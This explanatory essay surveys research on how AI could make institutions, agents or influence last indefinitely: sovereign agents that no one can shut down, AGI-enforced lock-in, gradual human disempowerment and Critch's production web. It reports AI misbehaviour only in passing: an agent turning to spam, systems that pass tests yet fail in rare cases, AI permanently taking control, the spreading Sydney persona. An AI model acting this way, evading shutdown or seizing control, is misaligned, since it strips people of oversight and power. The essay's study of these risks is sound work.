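Even a successful agent might not preserve its developer's intentions. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer sets the main goal, such as earning money, and that the agent changes only its methods. The agent that wrote product descriptions might then switch to sending spam if that paid better. It would still be pursuing the goal its developer wrote down, but in a way the developer would have rejected.

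### Programs that nobody can switch off alone

Some software already runs with nobody able to stop it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, explain that this depends on the infrastructure more than on the program's intelligence. Their basic example is the smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, which is a shared record that many independent computers keep and check. Nobody, including its developer, can change or end a smart contract unless its code allows it.

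Suppose someone puts $5,000 into a smart contract that will pay a food bank $10 a week whenever anyone requests it. The contract could keep paying for more than nine years after its author's death. Like a charitable trust, it follows a rule, but no court can easily adapt that rule if the food bank closes. Someone must also send the request each week and pay the network's fee, and other people must keep the network's computers running, which they do because they earn rewards for handling everyone's transactions. In Bellanca's terms, the contract is persistent but not self-reproducing.

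A modern AI model needs far more computing power than a smart contract can provide, so the agents Hu and Rong describe hold money on a blockchain but run on hardware rented from strangers. Some run inside a protected part of a chip, where even the computer's owner cannot read or alter the program. Hu and Rong call an agent "sovereign" if no single party can override it. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, because each layer of infrastructure adds some protection but the agent remains vulnerable if any layer fails.

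Spore.fun, a platform where agents can create new agents, comes close to the strongest form. Hu and Rong report that its developers can't shut down a running agent or access the keys to its money. People still maintain all the infrastructure the platform runs on, including the chips, internet connections and blockchain. Its agents raise funds by issuing digital tokens, which have value only while people want to buy them. Qu and colleagues consider most agents of this kind fragile because they depend on that single source of income.

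Truth Terminal, the best-known example, relied on people even more directly. The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created it as performance art, and it became popular by posting provocative messages on X. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin after it asked for money. Its supporters then launched a digital token called $GOAT, which peaked at a market value of $1 billion. Hu and Rong point out that Truth Terminal had not earned its Bitcoin and that X could have suspended its account at any time.

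## Could AI make institutions last indefinitely?

A government that automated its army, courts and tax offices would have plenty of money to run its AI systems, whereas a single AI agent may struggle to pay for its server. The government would also lose some of the usual causes of change, because its automated officials wouldn't retire, die or mutiny. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that such an institution could pursue its founders' goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

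The argument by Finnveden and colleagues assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It also assumes founders who already control most of the world's economic and military power. The founders' goal could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning a class of weapons or making everyone honour one religion. They would have to preserve a detailed record of their values, run AI systems that apply it faithfully, and prevent disruption. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

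### How reliable would it have to be?

If an institution has the same hazard rate *h* every year, its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. For an even chance of lasting that long, the hazard rate must be about

*h* = 0.693 / *T*

To have a half-life of a million years, an institution would need a hazard rate of about 0.00007% a year. National constitutions have a half-life of roughly 19 years, which implies a hazard rate of about 3.6% a year, some 50,000 times too high.

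Natural disasters alone might exceed the limit. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that such disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilisation. That is 0.0001% a year, so an institution as fragile as humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, even if nothing else could go wrong. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people mainly because they throw up dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, and AI systems could keep running on nuclear power or stored fuel.

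The record of the founders' values also has to survive. Suppose three computers each store the same yes-or-no answer, and each copy has a 1% chance of becoming wrong during the year. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 0.03%. Further copies reduce the risk very quickly.

| Copies | Chance that the majority becomes wrong in a year | Years until an error is as likely as not |
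|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2 million |

Seven copies are therefore enough to give one answer a better than even chance of lasting a million years, and 21 copies are enough for a record of a billion answers. Exact copying also avoids the losses that Liu found when each agent rewrote the previous agent's note.

These figures assume that something compares the copies every year and corrects any that disagree with the majority. Without these repairs, each copy would have an even chance of being wrong after 69 years, and a vote would be no better than a coin toss. The figures also assume that the copies fail independently. The institution would keep copies in many places because a fire can destroy every computer in a building, but distance wouldn't protect against a faulty software update that reached all of them.

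### How would an old text apply to new cases?

People can disagree about what a text means even when they have a perfect copy, as they did over Francis Jackson's bequest against slavery. Finnveden and colleagues suggest preserving a mind that could answer questions about the meaning. It might be a detailed computer model of a founder's brain, which nobody can yet make, or an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders.

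For each new problem, the institution would start the original mind afresh, so that years of other work couldn't have changed its values. It would give several copies the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. Copies that knew less about the case would check whether better-informed ones had broken a rule the founders never wanted broken. The institution would supervise the AI systems that did routine work and often reset them to a state it had already tested.

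These checks can't always resolve the disagreements they detect. A copy of Jackson's mind would need to learn about the Civil War before it could choose between schools and a campaign for the vote, and its choice might depend on which events it heard about first. In that case, his values wouldn't determine the answer. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could choose a safe second-best option and avoid the troublesome argument in future. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress. It would then keep its purpose by refusing to learn anything that might cast doubt on it, but if it stopped technology too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

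### Can AI systems hold the intended values?

Developers would first have to give an AI system the values the founders intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had solved this problem, but they thought a solution was likely with enough time and effort. They were less certain about this step than about storing information or preventing disruption. Developers can test an AI system in thousands of simulated crises and examine its internal workings, neither of which they can do with a human official.

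An AI system that passes every test might still behave badly in a rare situation that testers can't create, such as when it sees the solution to a mathematical problem too hard for them to solve. Finnveden and colleagues suggest close supervision whenever something unprecedented happens, along with tools that reveal what a system is thinking. Their proposal depends on those tools working on systems as capable as the people or AI systems using them.

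Error correction preserves a mistaken value as faithfully as a correct one. Voting among copies of one mind may not catch the mistake either, because the copies may all share the same bias. An institution could therefore keep its offices and procedures for a million years while pursuing something its founders never wanted. Finnveden and colleagues don't expect ordinary politics to return if alignment fails, because AI systems could permanently take control if people keep making them more capable without solving the problem.

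### Removing the causes of past collapses

No state has come close to lasting a million years, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove the main reasons.

| Source of instability | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when Germany lost the war | A world government or something similarly extensive |
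| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the direction of the communist Soviet Union and China | AI systems that don't age, with copies in many places |
| New technologies and ways of living | Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped to spread Protestantism | The discovery of all major technologies, or a lead too large for a new one to overturn |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup, or let one succeed | Automated security forces that share the institution's goal |

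The evidence is mixed on how much leaders' ageing contributes to political change. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so other threats must usually end a dictator's rule first.

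To prevent rebellion, an institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting enough computing power for this, perhaps as much as a human brain uses, cost about $10 an hour in 2022. That is $88,000 a year per person, or $700 trillion a year for eight billion people, several times the output of the world economy. At the slower of the historical rates they cite, a sixfold fall every decade, the price would fall a thousandfold in about 39 years, reducing the total to $700 billion a year. They think much less surveillance might be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space to found a rival.

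Rivalry is a harder problem, because the argument assumes that one institution has already defeated its rivals. Several AI-run states might still be competing, each with reasons to change its methods whenever another gained an advantage. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes two ways rivals could still reach a lasting settlement. If defence became much easier than attack, each could keep what it had. Rivals could also sign a treaty and build military AI systems that obeyed it, provided each side could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them.

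Neither a lasting defensive advantage nor a treaty of this kind is available today. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them, and the treaty would require far better methods of reading an AI system's goals. A single world power would avoid the problem, but Finnveden and colleagues say that hacking is their main uncertainty about outside attacks, since one successful attack could do more damage when power is centralised.

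### Lasting influence without perfect stability

An early event can affect the distant future even if no institution survives unchanged. MacAskill calls this persistent path dependence when the event could easily have turned out differently, its effects last for a substantial part of civilisation's future, and they predictably make that future better or worse.

Suppose a society can begin with constitution A or constitution B. Each century, it has a 10% chance of switching to the other constitution and a 5% chance of settling permanently on its current one. On average it will switch twice before it settles, so neither constitution is stable at first. But a society that begins with A has a 60% chance of settling on A, compared with 40% for one that begins with B, so the founders' choice still affects which constitution becomes permanent.

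MacAskill prefers this idea to lock-in partly because "lock-in" suggests that nobody can change the arrangement, whereas rulers might be able to change it but never want to. He also gives the example of the United States or China becoming the dominant power after AI far more capable than people arrives. The winning country's government might change greatly over the following centuries, but which country won could still affect how the future turned out.

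A regime that starts with little security might also last indefinitely, if its risk of losing power falls fast enough. MacAskill describes a world government that can hold power for ten years, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure 40 more. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk of losing power is 10% in the first of these periods and halves in each later one, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the government would be certain to lose power eventually.

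History gives little reason to expect an institution's risk of disappearing to fall. The listed companies that Daepp and colleagues studied faced much the same risk at every age. MacAskill expects new technology to lower the risk, because rulers could live indefinitely, hand enforcement to AI systems or design successors who share their values. He thinks events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be. That figure is a personal judgement and depends on his view that AGI will probably arrive within decades.

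### What if economies and states no longer need people?

Institutions could also escape human control without any founder planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

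In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their power as consumers. Firms that kept people in charge would decide more slowly and lose business to firms that didn't.

AI might also make states less dependent on their citizens. Governments that live on oil revenue can ignore taxpayers more easily because they depend on them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government dares to order, but an automated army might remove that limit.

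In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, but one that spread among AI systems could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Accounts of it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

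Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can't be relied on to correct one another. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies would also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

Trade, taxation and lawmaking could all continue, and even become more efficient, after they had stopped serving most people. Greif and Laitin's concept of quasi-parameters, conditions that people treat as fixed but that institutions gradually change, helps explain why this could go unnoticed. Today's institutions treat the need for human work as fixed, while their own incentives encourage firms to reduce it.

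### Critch's production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines how an economy might reach this point. Companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and companies without it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

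At first people receive plenty of cheap goods, so they find it hard to prove in court that the companies are harming them. By the time they agree that something is wrong, they can't stop the companies without cutting off their own supplies. The web eventually uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch tells three versions of the story, which all end the same way. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules fall behind those with looser ones. Critch calls the underlying competition a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to continue whoever carries out each step. He compares it to friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead the way, and anyone who wanders off catches up.

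This process would pass a version of the removal test. If a regulator closed one automated company, its competitors would take over its customers. But all three stories assume that competition outpaces regulation. They show what would follow from that assumption, and aren't independent evidence that the process would be so robust.

The production web also conflicts with the kind of institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, because it depends on competition that would have to end for their institution to last. A dominant government with reliable AI systems could shut the web down, so the two are alternative futures unless competition first produces a winner that makes its rules permanent.

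### Would owners and leaders keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, accepts that people might stop earning wages but questions whether they would all lose power. Some would still own companies, land and computers, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. People with money would also decide which films, news and companions AI systems made for them. On this view, the more likely danger is that a small group of owners and officials ends up with nearly all the power.

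Another objection in the critique is that this small group would have no clear reason to let itself lose control. Truthful AI systems would warn presidents and company heads where competition was leading. These leaders would be few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation, as it did between the two merchants. The critique's guess is that, even with alignment solved, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

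Defenders of the original argument reply that ownership and office can become formalities. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting with most of the wealth. Critics object to the royal example because English kings gave up much of their power only after a civil war and a revolution, which looks more like a sudden takeover than a gradual decline.

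The two sides also mean different things by alignment. Kulveit and colleagues expect many AI systems to do what an organisation asks while the organisation moves away from human interests. A lender's AI system could follow its instructions perfectly and still help to drive people out of their homes. The critique assumes that people could also have AI systems that told them the truth and represented their interests. Solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't guarantee this, because flattering products might sell better. The critique accepts this possibility in a more sympathetic version of the scenario, in which people choose AI systems that play down the risks.

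Much depends on how far protecting people slows a firm's growth, which neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor Critch's stories estimate. Suppose two groups of firms start out equal in size. One protects people and grows by 9.5% a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 10%. After a century, the first group makes up 39% of their combined size. If protecting people cut its growth to 8%, it would make up 14%. In the first case, there would be ample time to change the rules, especially as the trend would be visible for decades.

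The critique makes a good case that some people would probably keep control if AI systems were truthful and loyal to them. For everyone else, this might feel much like losing power to machines. But it might be easier to reverse, because identifiable rulers can change their minds, make concessions or face organised opposition.

### Could people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it down. They portray people as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

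AI might also spread at different speeds and have different effects from country to country, instead of causing the global loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's protections for workers could soften job losses, and that China's government could control both the technology and the public debate about it. He expects major disruption, which he calls a "social singularity", even before AI becomes powerful enough to take over, because people will react to what they think is coming.

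The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they propose measures such as human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue and AI representatives that argue for people's interests. But they treat most limits on AI as temporary, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them. A country that adopted strict rules on its own might also fall behind its rivals.

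Historical resistance is weaker evidence than it appears. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breakers were often short-lived. Strikers also have power because employers need them, and automation would change that. The Hollywood writers could stop productions by staying at home, but workers whom AI had already replaced could not. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while firms still need staff and governments still need soldiers.

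### Would permanence be a bad thing?

The methods that could preserve a dictatorship could also preserve a democracy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to permanently protect some basic human rights, or permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. Some stability may even be necessary to stop a later group from permanently imposing worse values. Finnveden and colleagues favour an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection.

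Germany's constitution bans abolishing its protection of human dignity, but the ban relies on judges and officials to respect it. AI systems could enforce such a ban even if every official wanted to break it. That would make a good rule safer, but nobody could then remove a bad one by replacing the constitution, which is the usual remedy when a constitution is too hard to amend.

Founders can also be wrong about what deserves protection. The US Constitution of 1787 contained clauses that protected slavery, and a system that enforced its drafters' wishes forever might have kept those clauses. MacAskill worries that people who could choose their successors' values would remove one source of moral progress, since new generations often question what their parents accepted.

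Finnveden and colleagues point out that founders needn't decide everything at once. They could make society stable for a few decades, keep debating their values and extend the arrangement as they became more confident. MacAskill sees a danger in this approach too, because even a minimal set of shared rules could lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in.
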